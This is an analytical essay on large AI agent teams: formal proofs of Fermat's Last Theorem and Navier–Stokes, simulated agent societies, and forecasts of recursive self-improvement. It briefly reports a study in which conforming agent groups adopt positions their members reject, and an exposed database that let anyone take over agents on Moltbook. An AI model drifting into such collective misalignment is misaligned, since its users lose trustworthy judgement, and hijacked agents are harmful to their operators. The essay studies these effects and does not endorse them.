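In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), agents translated a graduate textbook of about 500 pages into Lean in a week. The project cost around $100,000. It used 30,000 agents in total, but most had one short task, so far fewer ran at any one time. Some agents wrote statements, some proved them, and others reviewed the results for mathematical accuracy and code quality.

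All finished work had to pass through a single merge queue. By the time a piece reached the front, the main version had often changed so much that the agent had to revise its work and queue again. Lean made the wait longer because it must recompile every file that depends on a changed proof.

Prove2Me avoids this by storing each statement separately from its proof. Other files refer only to the statement, so an agent can replace a proof without affecting them. The platform also links each statement to the smaller ones that agents split it into, forming a shared graph. Agents can search this graph for statements that still need proofs and for results they can reuse.

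### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Writing the proof in Lean meant supplying every step that Wiles and the work he relied on had left to the reader. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task thought the result showed what formalisation can now do but revealed nothing about mathematics.

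Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof in September 2026, from a run the month before. In earlier, failed attempts, the agents made some progress but then lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab at Columbia University. DAPLab concludes that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The success after the move supports this, although the successful team also had work from the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

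Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day record. The team had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth, and it proved nearly 20,000 more in the last five days. The pace may have increased partly because agents split the large statements into smaller pieces, which gave them more to work on separately. The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major step would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

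In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) calls this a toy experiment. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. They stored code in a Git repository and used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
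| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | One seventh as much |
| Model | Research model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Supplied at the start | The final statement, plus public Lean libraries | 60 statements with their definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 proved lemmas |
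| Coordination | Prove2Me's statement graph | Lead agent, Git and a general database |
| Human direction | Occasional advice on priorities | None |

The November team finished about nine times as fast as the September team, with twenty times as many agents if "dozens" means 50. Team size alone probably doesn't explain the speedup, because the November team also needed only about a third as many tokens. It wrote them about three times as fast, at about 70 million an hour compared with 23 million, and these two factors together give the ninefold speedup.

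The drop in token use could have come entirely from other changes. A better model may find shorter proofs. A single lemma can rest on thousands of others, which the November team didn't have to prove again, so the 47 lemmas could have saved much more work than their tiny share of the 29,511 theorems suggests. The 60 statements also gave the November team a division of the problem that was known to work, which the September team had to find for itself.

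The larger number of agents plausibly explains the faster writing, but even writing speed rose much less than team size. Agents may have spent longer waiting for tasks or for Lean to compile, or the newer model may produce text at a different speed. Comparing the two projects therefore doesn't give a usable estimate of how much the extra agents contributed.

The November run limits the conclusions that the September failures support. A shared statement graph enabled one team to recover, but a later team managed without Prove2Me. That team still had a list of milestones and a shared record of who was doing what, so agents may need some common view of the project but not that particular platform.

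#### The limit near 100 agents

Before the November run, Anthropic ran whole teams on one shared machine. More than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic then gave each agent its own small virtual machine, which allowed the team to grow to 1,000 agents.

A chart of those earlier runs might have shown performance declining near 100 agents, much as it would if the agents had been interfering with one another. Adding computers would fix a hardware shortage but not interference between agents. Gloeckle and colleagues had a similar difficulty when eight machines shared one network directory, and copying files or compiling code sometimes took so long that it failed.

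### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

Unlike the Fermat teams, which translated a known proof, OpenAI's agents had to find one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long asked whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that the company's agents had proved it could, by constructing a vortex that shrinks and speeds up. This settled one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

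On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open problem on the Clay list and some easier problems. Agents could communicate within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that slows a fluid's motion. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its Codex software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents working at the same time.

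In this arrangement, as in the phased organisation that did best on Lattimer and colleagues' 23 mathematics problems, agents explore separately before pooling ideas. But people made several of the important decisions, including which problem to pursue and when to pool ideas.

The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. OpenAI concentrated its resources on the problem only after the 50-hour result, so the 10,000 agents did not all work on it throughout. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof relied heavily on an existing strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to build a fluid's breakdown from an infinite series of layers, but could not keep the force on the fluid smooth.

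#### Messages and cost

The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents evidently worked mostly alone. A group of 10,000 agents has almost 50 million possible pairs. If each message went to one agent, at most about one pair in 18 exchanged a message. If every message had gone to everyone, each agent would have had millions to read. The agents must have communicated in smaller groups or read selectively, but OpenAI doesn't describe how.

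OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of computation at several million dollars. As a check, Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, excluding input tokens.

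#### The formal check and the dispute

After the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. In the Fermat projects, by contrast, Lean checked each piece as the agents built the proof. The later check guarantees that the final Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it kept mistakes from spreading during the search. The agents may have followed many wrong leads before finding one that worked.

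Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and had put their drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those drafts. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified usage data had helped its models.

### The classification of finite simple groups

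A very long proof does not necessarily need thousands of agents. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents at a time to translate this proof into Lean in 24 days. The Lean version has 43.1 million lines, more than three times as many as Anthropic's September proof.

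In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, the agents started from a plan of the proof. The paper credits 31 people, so human direction probably mattered more in this project than in either Fermat project.

The project also showed that checking catches errors in the source articles as well as in the agents' work. Most of the source errors were misprints or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the team took another route to avoid a flaw in the published argument. Agents that only summarised the articles for one another could have carried that flaw into the final result.

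Axiom's dozens of agents produced about 1.8 million lines a day, slightly more than the 1.6 million a day from Anthropic's 1,000 agents. Line counts are a misleading way to compare the teams' productivity, because their Fermat proofs differ sevenfold in length but prove the same theorem.

### How many agents the problems needed

In these projects, 1,000 agents finished one connected proof without human direction, and about 10,000 took part in a successful search for a new one. Nobody has to repeat the runs to trust the proofs, but a single success doesn't show how often a team of that size would succeed, or how much longer, if at all, a tenth as many agents would have taken.

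Some results suggest that much smaller teams can also produce substantial proofs. About 100 agents solved the problem of fluids without viscosity. In three days, Anthropic researchers using three personal subscriptions and Prove2Me formalised Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. These results don't show how a small team would have done on Navier–Stokes, which is a different problem.

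The large size of the winning Navier–Stokes group is also weak evidence that cooperation helped. In a hypothetical case with one group of 10,000 agents and ten groups of 100, if every agent had the same chance of finding the proof and cooperation made no difference, the large group would still find it first 91% of the time, because it has 91% of the agents. OpenAI doesn't give the sizes of the other groups.

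When a reliable check can identify a correct proof, adding separate groups also raises the chance of solving a problem, because only one group has to succeed. Researchers could test whether cooperation helps beyond this by giving 10,000 agents the same open problems in three arrangements: as one group, as 100 groups of 100, and as 10,000 independent agents.

Anthropic's 60 statements would make a good test of how team size affects speed. Teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents could start with the same model, lemmas and database, with each agent on its own virtual machine. Researchers could record when each team proved each statement and how many tokens it used. If the team of 100 finished almost as soon as the team of 1,000, most of the extra agents would have been waiting for work or duplicating other agents' work.

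## Simulated societies of agents

In a simulated society, each agent plays a character in a game or posts on an imitation social network, and researchers observe how the population behaves. Some of the largest agent counts come from these simulations. Reports about them often conflate three claims: that many agents can run at once, that social patterns such as fashions and factions appear among them, and that larger groups solve problems better. Most of the evidence concerns the first two claims.

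### A town of 25 agents

The usual design comes from Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who filled a simulated town with 25 agents running a version of ChatGPT. The design has five main parts:

- *Profile.* A paragraph describes the agent's job, character and relationships. The harness stores each statement as one of the agent's first memories.
- *Memory.* The harness adds everything the agent observes to a dated list.
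- *Retrieval.* The list soon becomes too long for the model to read, so the harness selects the memories that matter most at that moment.
- *Reflection.* Two or three times a day, the model reads the latest 100 memories and draws conclusions, for example that a student is dedicated to his research. These become memories too.
- *Shared world.* A server tracks every agent and object, tells each agent what is happening nearby and carries out its actions.

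Retrieval adds up three scores for each memory. Recency falls by 0.5% for each hour of game time since the agent last used the memory. Importance is the model's rating from 1 to 10, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. When a classmate mentions an exam, the memory of a conversation about chemistry last week can therefore outrank the memory of this morning's breakfast.

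One agent, Isabella, started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. After two days of game time, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 she had invited came. Four of the seven who didn't come said they were interested but hadn't planned to go. The number of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

To compare the agents with people, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents and asked 100 evaluators to rank the answers by believability. The full design's answers ranked above those from versions without reflection or memory, and above those that human workers wrote in character. The agents still sometimes behaved unrealistically. Some walked into shops that had closed, and an agent named Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion, possibly because the model was trained to follow instructions. The simulation cost thousands of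 dollars and took several days to run.

### Hundreds of agents in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, put agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. Altera describes societies of 10 to more than 1,000 agents, but most of the experiments used far fewer than 1,000.

| Subject | Agents | Duration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 30 | 20 minutes | Agents with identical personalities took up lasting roles, such as farmer or guard |
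| Taxes | 29 | 20 minutes | Campaigners changed the tax law, and payments followed |
| Relationships | 50 | Over 4 hours | Agents judged one another's likeability better over time |
| Culture and religion | 500 | Over 2 hours | Fashions differed between towns, and talk of one religion spread |

Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the game server, and some agents stopped responding at times. The results on culture come from a single run with 500 agents.

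The tax experiment is the better controlled of the two experiments on social influence. In one run with three anti-tax campaigners, the agents cut the rate from 20% to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9% of what the agents owned. When Altera blocked changes to the law, payments stayed the same. In the religion experiment, 20 priests preached Pastafarianism, a parody religion. Altera counted other agents as converts if they used the religion's name or the words "Spaghetti Monster", so an agent that declined to become a Pastafarian could still be counted.

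Altera also measured how many kinds of item agents could collect. In four hours, 49 agents found about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 kinds between them, and then the total levelled off. They played under the same conditions as an earlier group whose members started too far apart to meet. The total therefore measures what agents found separately and provides little evidence about cooperation.

### A million accounts

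*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated the social networks X and Reddit with agents running the small model Llama-3-8B. A recommendation system chooses which posts each agent sees, and the agent can then like, repost, comment or follow someone. The largest simulation had a million ordinary users and 196 "core" users with many followers. It covered three hours of simulated time in 60 three-minute steps and ran on 24 processors within a week.

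Only about 10,000 of the million agents were active at a time, because an ordinary user had a 1% chance of becoming active at each step. If these chances were independent, about 55% of ordinary users (0.99^60) did nothing in all 60 steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that some actions in OASIS do not call a language model at all. AgentTorch, another simulator, reaches 8.4 million agents by using the model to represent types of people, such as an age group, instead of individuals.

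Yang and colleagues compared smaller simulations with human data. On 198 real rumours from Twitter, the simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30% on average. The simulation matched the number of people reached fairly well, but its chains of reposts were too short. The match also depended on human data that the researchers supplied, and it got worse when they replaced users' real hours of activity with constant activity. On Reddit comments that started with one dislike, agents tended to add more dislikes, while people tended to raise the score. Adding agents would not remove that difference if all the agents had the same tendency.

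In the first of two OASIS experiments that varied the population size, the 196 core users advised a writer on whether to risk attempting a great novel. When 10,000 other users joined, the core users' advice became more varied and a judging model rated it more helpful. The rating rose again with 100,000 others. This is the closest OASIS comes to showing that a larger society does better work. But the question has no right answer, and the core users had more varied posts to read in the larger populations, so a single agent that read the same posts might have improved as much.

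The second experiment used false posts. Giving a post an initial dislike made no difference to how strongly commenters disagreed with it when there were 100 agents, but increased disagreement when there were 10,000. Larger simulations also produce more comments, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

### Patterns without complex agents

AgentSociety, which Piao, Yan and colleagues released in 2025, falls between Project Sid and OASIS in size. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that it has more than 10,000 agents. The patterns it produces include polarisation, in which opinions move apart as agents talk.

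Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, asked how much such a result depends on having a language model in every agent. He replaced each agent with an equation of 2 to 12 parameters, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand answers from a real model, and ran the society on a laptop. The equations reproduced the main patterns of eight simulations, including AgentSociety and OASIS. To study polarisation, he measured how far a DeepSeek agent changes its attitude after a conversation. Earlier conversations had about 47% as much influence as the latest one, and nearly all of that came from the most recent few of them, so an equation with a short memory was enough.

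Some patterns do not depend on the agents' decisions. In EconAgent, a simulated economy, each household decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. The simulation follows Okun's law, under which output falls as unemployment rises, with a reported correlation of −0.918. Itkin found a correlation of −0.998 when households decided whether to work by tossing a coin. The simulation calculates output from the number of workers, so the law holds whatever the households decide.

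Inflation also tended to fall as unemployment rose, and this pattern did depend on the households' decisions. The correlation between the two strengthened from −0.29 with 20 simulated households to −0.86 with 500. The households followed the same rule at both sizes, but averaging over more of them reduced the noise. A social pattern can therefore become visible in a large population without any agent gaining a new ability.

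### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, ScienceAlert, August 2026) describes how large groups of agents can settle on the same arbitrary choice. The article covers research that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia published in *Science Advances* as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. That paper grew out of their 2024 preprint, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*. The research takes its prompting method from earlier work by De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia on social networks among language models, and its mathematics from the physics of magnets.

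The experiment works as follows:

1. Half the agents start with the opinion "k" and half with "z".
2. The harness picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, with random names and their current opinions.
3. It asks which opinion the agent wants to support and records the answer.
4. It repeats this until everyone agrees or each agent has had about ten turns.

The agents have no memory of earlier turns and get no reward for agreeing. The prompt calls the other agents "friends", which might encourage conformity, but the most capable models gave much the same results with other wordings. The researchers used letters instead of "yes" and "no" because models strongly prefer "yes". They also swapped the letters at random so that a slight preference for one could not decide the outcome.

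#### The rule each agent follows

Let m be the lead of one opinion as a share of the group. If 60% of agents support k and 40% support z, then m is 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses k is approximately

½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. When 60% support k, an agent chooses k with probability 50% if β is 0, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3. At β = 1, the agent roughly copies the existing split, so a small majority doesn't grow. It tends to shrink if β is lower and grow if β is higher. In the preprint, the formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

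#### Where agreement breaks down

Full agreement requires a stronger majority force than a lasting majority does. When nearly everyone supports k, an agent still chooses z with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters is therefore about Ne^(−2β), which is below one only if

β > ½ log N

where log is the natural logarithm. The required force is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, however, the measured force falls as the group grows. The critical size is where the falling force meets the rising requirement.

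| Model | Groups of 50 | Estimated critical size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Never agreed | Not reported |
| Llama 3 70B | Moved towards agreement but ran out of time | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Always agreed | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Always agreed | Not measured because of cost |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not reported | Above 1,000 |

The time needed to agree grows only with the logarithm of N below the critical size but exponentially above it, so larger groups can still agree but take impractically long. When 150 Llama agents failed to agree, De Marzo and colleagues divided them by opinion and started again with each group. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, as one group of 25 did.

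The evidence at 1,000 agents is limited. In the preprint, GPT-4 Turbo has only one completed run at that size, and the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is estimated from its measured majority force. The comparison in the title is with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. Reading a list of letters is much simpler than maintaining a relationship, so the agents have not directly exceeded a human limit.

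#### A retest with newer models

Itkin remeasured the majority force in six models, some of them newer, by asking for individual decisions instead of running whole groups. Agents always followed a 75% majority, however long the list, but some models missed slight majorities in long lists. When he added a count of the two opinions to GPT-4o's prompt, its majority force no longer fell with group size. GPT-4o could also identify the more common opinion in long lists when asked directly. It evidently doesn't always count when asked only for its own opinion, so a harness could raise the critical size by supplying the count.

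Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority so consistently that Itkin found no critical size. He also reports none for DeepSeek, whose majority force β stayed near 1.9, but he requires only that β stay above 1, which produces a lasting majority rather than full agreement. At β = 1.9, full agreement is likely only up to about 45 agents. In larger groups, the formula predicts that about 97% will hold the same opinion, which would be enough for many practical purposes. This weaker standard also helps explain why his estimate for GPT-4o is about 900 agents instead of 80.

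#### Agreement in other settings

Group size mattered less when agents did not have to read a list of everyone's opinions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had pairs of agents choose a letter and rewarded them for choosing the same one. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings. Groups of 24 settled on one letter, and groups of up to 200 did so about as quickly, measured in rounds per agent. It probably helped that agents in larger groups had no more to read.

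Agreement can also fail in small groups when there are more options. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked small Qwen models to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Success fell from 47% with four agents to 33% with 16, mostly because groups ran out of time. These agents had explicit instructions to agree, unlike those choosing between k and z. Even with no saboteurs present, mentioning possible saboteurs in the prompt lowered the success rate of the stronger of the two models from 75% to 59%.

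Even full agreement is not evidence of good judgement. In Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo warns that following a majority involves no division of labour. Dolan also describes a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues' *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), in which groups of 50 agents often settled on positions that their members tended to reject when asked alone. A few agents that never changed their opinion could tip a group into such a position, and the group kept it after those agents left.

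### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents also work as personal assistants or programming tools. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records more than 2.8 million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers the site's first eight months, counts about 185,000 active agents, 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The active agents equal less than 7% of the earlier registration figure.

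It is also unclear how many agents acted on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site without human users, while *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* mentions continuing debate about whether humans are present and whether accounts belong to agents. Agents can link their accounts to their human operators but don't have to. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. An operator can also tell an agent what to post, so a surprising post may reflect a person's instructions, and the total number of posts doesn't show how many posts people directed.

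The site does show many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and co-workers that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human communities. Such inequality could arise without conversation if agents mostly saw the posts at the top of a ranking and voted on them separately.

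*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that early discussions on the site consisted more of parallel reactions and posts that drew little response than of sustained conversation. Posts on the site average nearly five comments, but five agents can each reply to a post without reading one another's replies. The patterns in posts and votes are therefore weak evidence of collective learning. It would be stronger evidence if a programming agent fixed more bugs after reading other agents' advice than an identical agent that had not read it.

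## What the measurements imply for forecasts about AI research collectives

Once AI systems can do AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers may find still better algorithms. Forecasters call this loop recursive self-improvement. If each round makes the next one faster, the result is an intelligence explosion. The strength of the loop depends partly on how much an extra researcher adds when thousands are already at work. Experiments on agent teams are one of the few sources of evidence about this effect.

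### How growth models count researchers

Growth models usually assume that N researchers working at the same time make progress N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is the parallelization exponent. If λ is 1, a thousand researchers are a thousand times as fast as one. If λ is less than 1, some of their effort goes into duplicated work or coordination. The table shows the speed of a group relative to one researcher.

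| Researchers | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,800 | 251 |

Doubling the speed takes 2.7 times as many researchers if λ is 0.7 and 5.7 times as many if it is 0.4.

With a lower exponent, automation brings a smaller initial jump in speed, but an explosion is still possible. To see why, let A be the quality of AI algorithms, and suppose its percentage growth rate is proportional to

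N^λ × A^(−β)

where β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as algorithms improve. If A grew at a steady rate in the past while N also grew, the two effects must have cancelled out. In that case, λ times the growth rate of N equals β times the growth rate of A. Historical growth rates therefore give the ratio λ/β but not λ itself. If algorithm quality grew 1.5 times as fast as research effort, the ratio is 1.5 whether λ is 0.7 or 0.4.

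After full automation, N rises in proportion to algorithm quality A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β) and keeps rising as long as λ is larger than β. If λ/β is 1.5, each doubling of A speeds up progress by 18% when λ is 0.7 and by 10% when λ is 0.4. According to Trammell, forecasters conventionally use historical growth rates in this way to judge whether the loop would explode. The method works only if λ stays the same for groups far larger than any in the historical data.

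### Estimating λ from coding agents

The best available timings come from the experiment in which Zhan and colleagues had teams of different sizes rebuild the document converter pandoc. The team of eight had passed 30% of the hidden tests by the 90-minute checkpoint, and the team of 128 by the 30-minute checkpoint. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore three times as fast, which gives

λ = log 3 / log 16 ≈ 0.40

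This figure is too low because the harness launched the agents gradually. Over the first half-hour, an average of only about 30 of the 128 agents were running, whereas all eight agents in the smaller team were running within four minutes. The larger team therefore had only about four times as many running agents as the smaller one, which gives a λ of 0.8.

Zhan and colleagues also ran a team of 32, which passed the same level by the 60-minute checkpoint, so there are two more pairs to compare.

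| Teams compared | Speedup | λ from team size | λ from average agents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 32 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 32 and 128 | 2 | 0.50 | 7.7 |
| 8 and 128 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

An exponent of 7.7 would mean that doubling a team makes it about 200 times as fast, which is implausible. The teams of 32 and 128 had the same number of agents for the first 15 minutes, and the smaller team may have passed 30% at any time between 30 and 60 minutes. The same uncertainty about timing affects the other pairs. If the team of eight reached 30% just after the 60-minute checkpoint, the estimate of 0.81 falls to 0.5. If the team of 128 reached 30% well before its first checkpoint, the estimate rises above 1.

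All three estimates also come from one run per team on one program. Lyu and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same benchmark differed by about seven points on average, enough to move a team's result to a different checkpoint.

#### Using the final scores instead

The final scores avoid the problem of checkpoints, but their ratio doesn't measure how much more work a team did. On pandoc, the team of 1,024 scored 55%, which is 1.6 times the single agent's 34%. The ratio of work done may differ, because no team can score more than 100% and the tests that remain after the first third are probably harder.

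A fairer method compares the benefit of extra agents with the benefit of extra time. Suppose a lone agent gains five points whenever its working time doubles, and a team gains two points whenever its size doubles. Doubling the team is then worth 0.4 of a doubling in time, so λ is 0.4.

On pandoc, the score rose by an average of 2.4 points per doubling of team size from one agent to 128. A single agent scored below 30% after two hours and 34% after six, so it gained at least 2.5 points per doubling of time, and λ is about 1 or lower. If the agent's score after two hours was 25%, λ would be 0.43. A full record of the single agent's progress would therefore give a better estimate than the checkpoints do, but only for one program.

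It also might not apply to research. The agents could run the original pandoc at any time to find out what to build next, but a research team has no finished answer to consult.

### Faster work and harder problems

Naam argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion overestimate how much extra agents help. He thinks a larger team can solve many problems sooner, but that its advantage on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may disappear. His charts compare the gains measured in experiments with those assumed in forecasting models, first for up to 100 agents and then extrapolated to a billion. He scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals 1. At a billion agents, the forecasters' curves are orders of magnitude higher than the experimental ones.

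Some of that difference would appear even if both kinds of curve described the same team. With λ = 0.4, going from one agent to a billion increases speed by about 2,600 of Naam's units, while a test score that rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in agents gains only nine units. But if a lone agent gains a fixed number of points each time its working time doubles, a team whose speed grows as N^0.4 would produce the same steady rise in score with each tenfold increase in agents. A flattening score therefore doesn't rule out a constant exponent. A billion agents is also far beyond the measured range, since the largest team in any of the projects described earlier had about 10,000.

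Naam's distinction between speed and problem-solving power is still useful, but the evidence for it is mixed. The plateaus in voting and debate support him. Tests on harder problems with clear feedback are less favourable to him. On ARC-AGI-3, Park and colleagues' communicating teams outperformed independent agents by a margin that grew with team size. Lattimer and colleagues' phased organisation solved more than twice as many difficult mathematics problems as independent agents, though it may have used more computation. These results show that teams can solve problems their members usually can't solve alone, but they don't show whether the gains continue with millions of agents.

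Naam considers it an open question whether teams can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that a self-sustaining loop might require. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like. He proposes measures to track and makes predictions about newly released data from Anthropic.

#### More tokens than experiments

Naam also relies on figures from inside a laboratory. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he had already argued that the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself, and his October essay repeats one of the main findings. He reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens counted as researchers and experiments as progress, λ would be log 1.6 / log 124, or about 0.1.

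Neither substitution is reliable. Token use can rise greatly without any increase in the number of agents, because an agent reads more code or reasons for longer. Experiments also need chips, which extra tokens don't provide. The number of experiments doesn't measure how well researchers chose them. The comparison is better evidence that something other than thinking limits the number of experiments than it is evidence about how well agents cooperate.

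### A ceiling that better tools can raise

Trammell objects that the standard models set no upper limit on speed: with N^λ, enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot-building factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell calls this kind of tool "parallelization technology". In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology needed to use it all at the same time.

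He sees two such bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that agents have to avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they learn. The second is that experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates the second bottleneck with a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. Each new step is a variant of an earlier one, as in a search for a better way to train a model. Chai measures how much work a simulated team does by the share of steps it finishes, and the quality of that work by the best result among them.

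An invented example shows how quickly returns can fall in such a search. Each day, every agent tests one random change to the current training recipe, and the next day they all start from the best version so far. The effects of the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, so half the changes make the recipe worse.

| Agents | Speed relative to one agent | λ since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
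| 1 | 1.0 | |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 0.11 |

A thousand agents would be only eight times as fast as one, but a forecaster who tested one agent and a group of ten would estimate λ at 0.59 and expect the thousand to be 57 times as fast.

The decline depends on how often a change is a major breakthrough. Under a bell curve, very large improvements almost never happen. If they are more common, so that an improvement ten times as large is only about 300 times as rare, the best result of N attempts grows roughly as N^0.4, and the exponent stays near 0.4 however large the team is. Assuming a constant λ for this kind of search therefore means assuming that the largest discoveries are far larger than typical ones and that a bigger team will keep finding them.

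#### How fast the ceiling would have to rise

Better parallelization technology is itself a product of research, so the ceiling can rise as research advances. Trammell distinguishes three cases.

| How quickly parallelization technology improves | What happens after automation |
|---|---|
| At least as quickly as research effort grows | An explosion, as in the standard models |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technological frontier | A slower explosion |
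| Only quickly enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster but doesn't keep accelerating |

He thinks automated research would probably still lead to an explosion, but that historical growth rates are not enough to predict whether or when it would happen. Automation might also cause one large jump in how many researchers can work together, because copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records.

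Coding projects show both the ceiling and ways to raise it. When Cursor's agents shared one lock, twenty of them did about as much work as one to three, which corresponds to a λ between 0 and 0.37. Dividing the project among planners later kept hundreds of agents busy, and a new test program let Carlini's 16 agents stop fixing the same bug.

These examples support Trammell's claim that tools limit how many agents are useful. They provide much less evidence about his three cases, which depend on whether tools can keep improving as fast as the number of agents grows. It is much easier to fix a badly designed lock than to shorten a training run whose steps have to happen in order.

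### More agents, better training and better institutions

Zhan and colleagues at Microsoft Research are more optimistic than Naam. They describe the number of agents as a new scaling dimension, which would make it another way to improve AI systems besides larger models and longer reasoning. They also argue that larger organisations of agents could expand the frontier of general intelligence. Their results support the weaker claim that a large team achieves more in six hours than a small one.

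The stronger claim requires a task that a lone agent could not finish even with more time. The experiment provides slight evidence that such tasks exist, because lone agents rarely kept working for six hours and the harness had to prompt them to look for more to do. A longer test could settle whether pandoc is such a task. If a lone agent levelled off below 55% however long it worked, the team would have gained ability as well as speed. If it eventually reached 55%, the result would fit Naam's view.

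#### Agents that learn to cooperate

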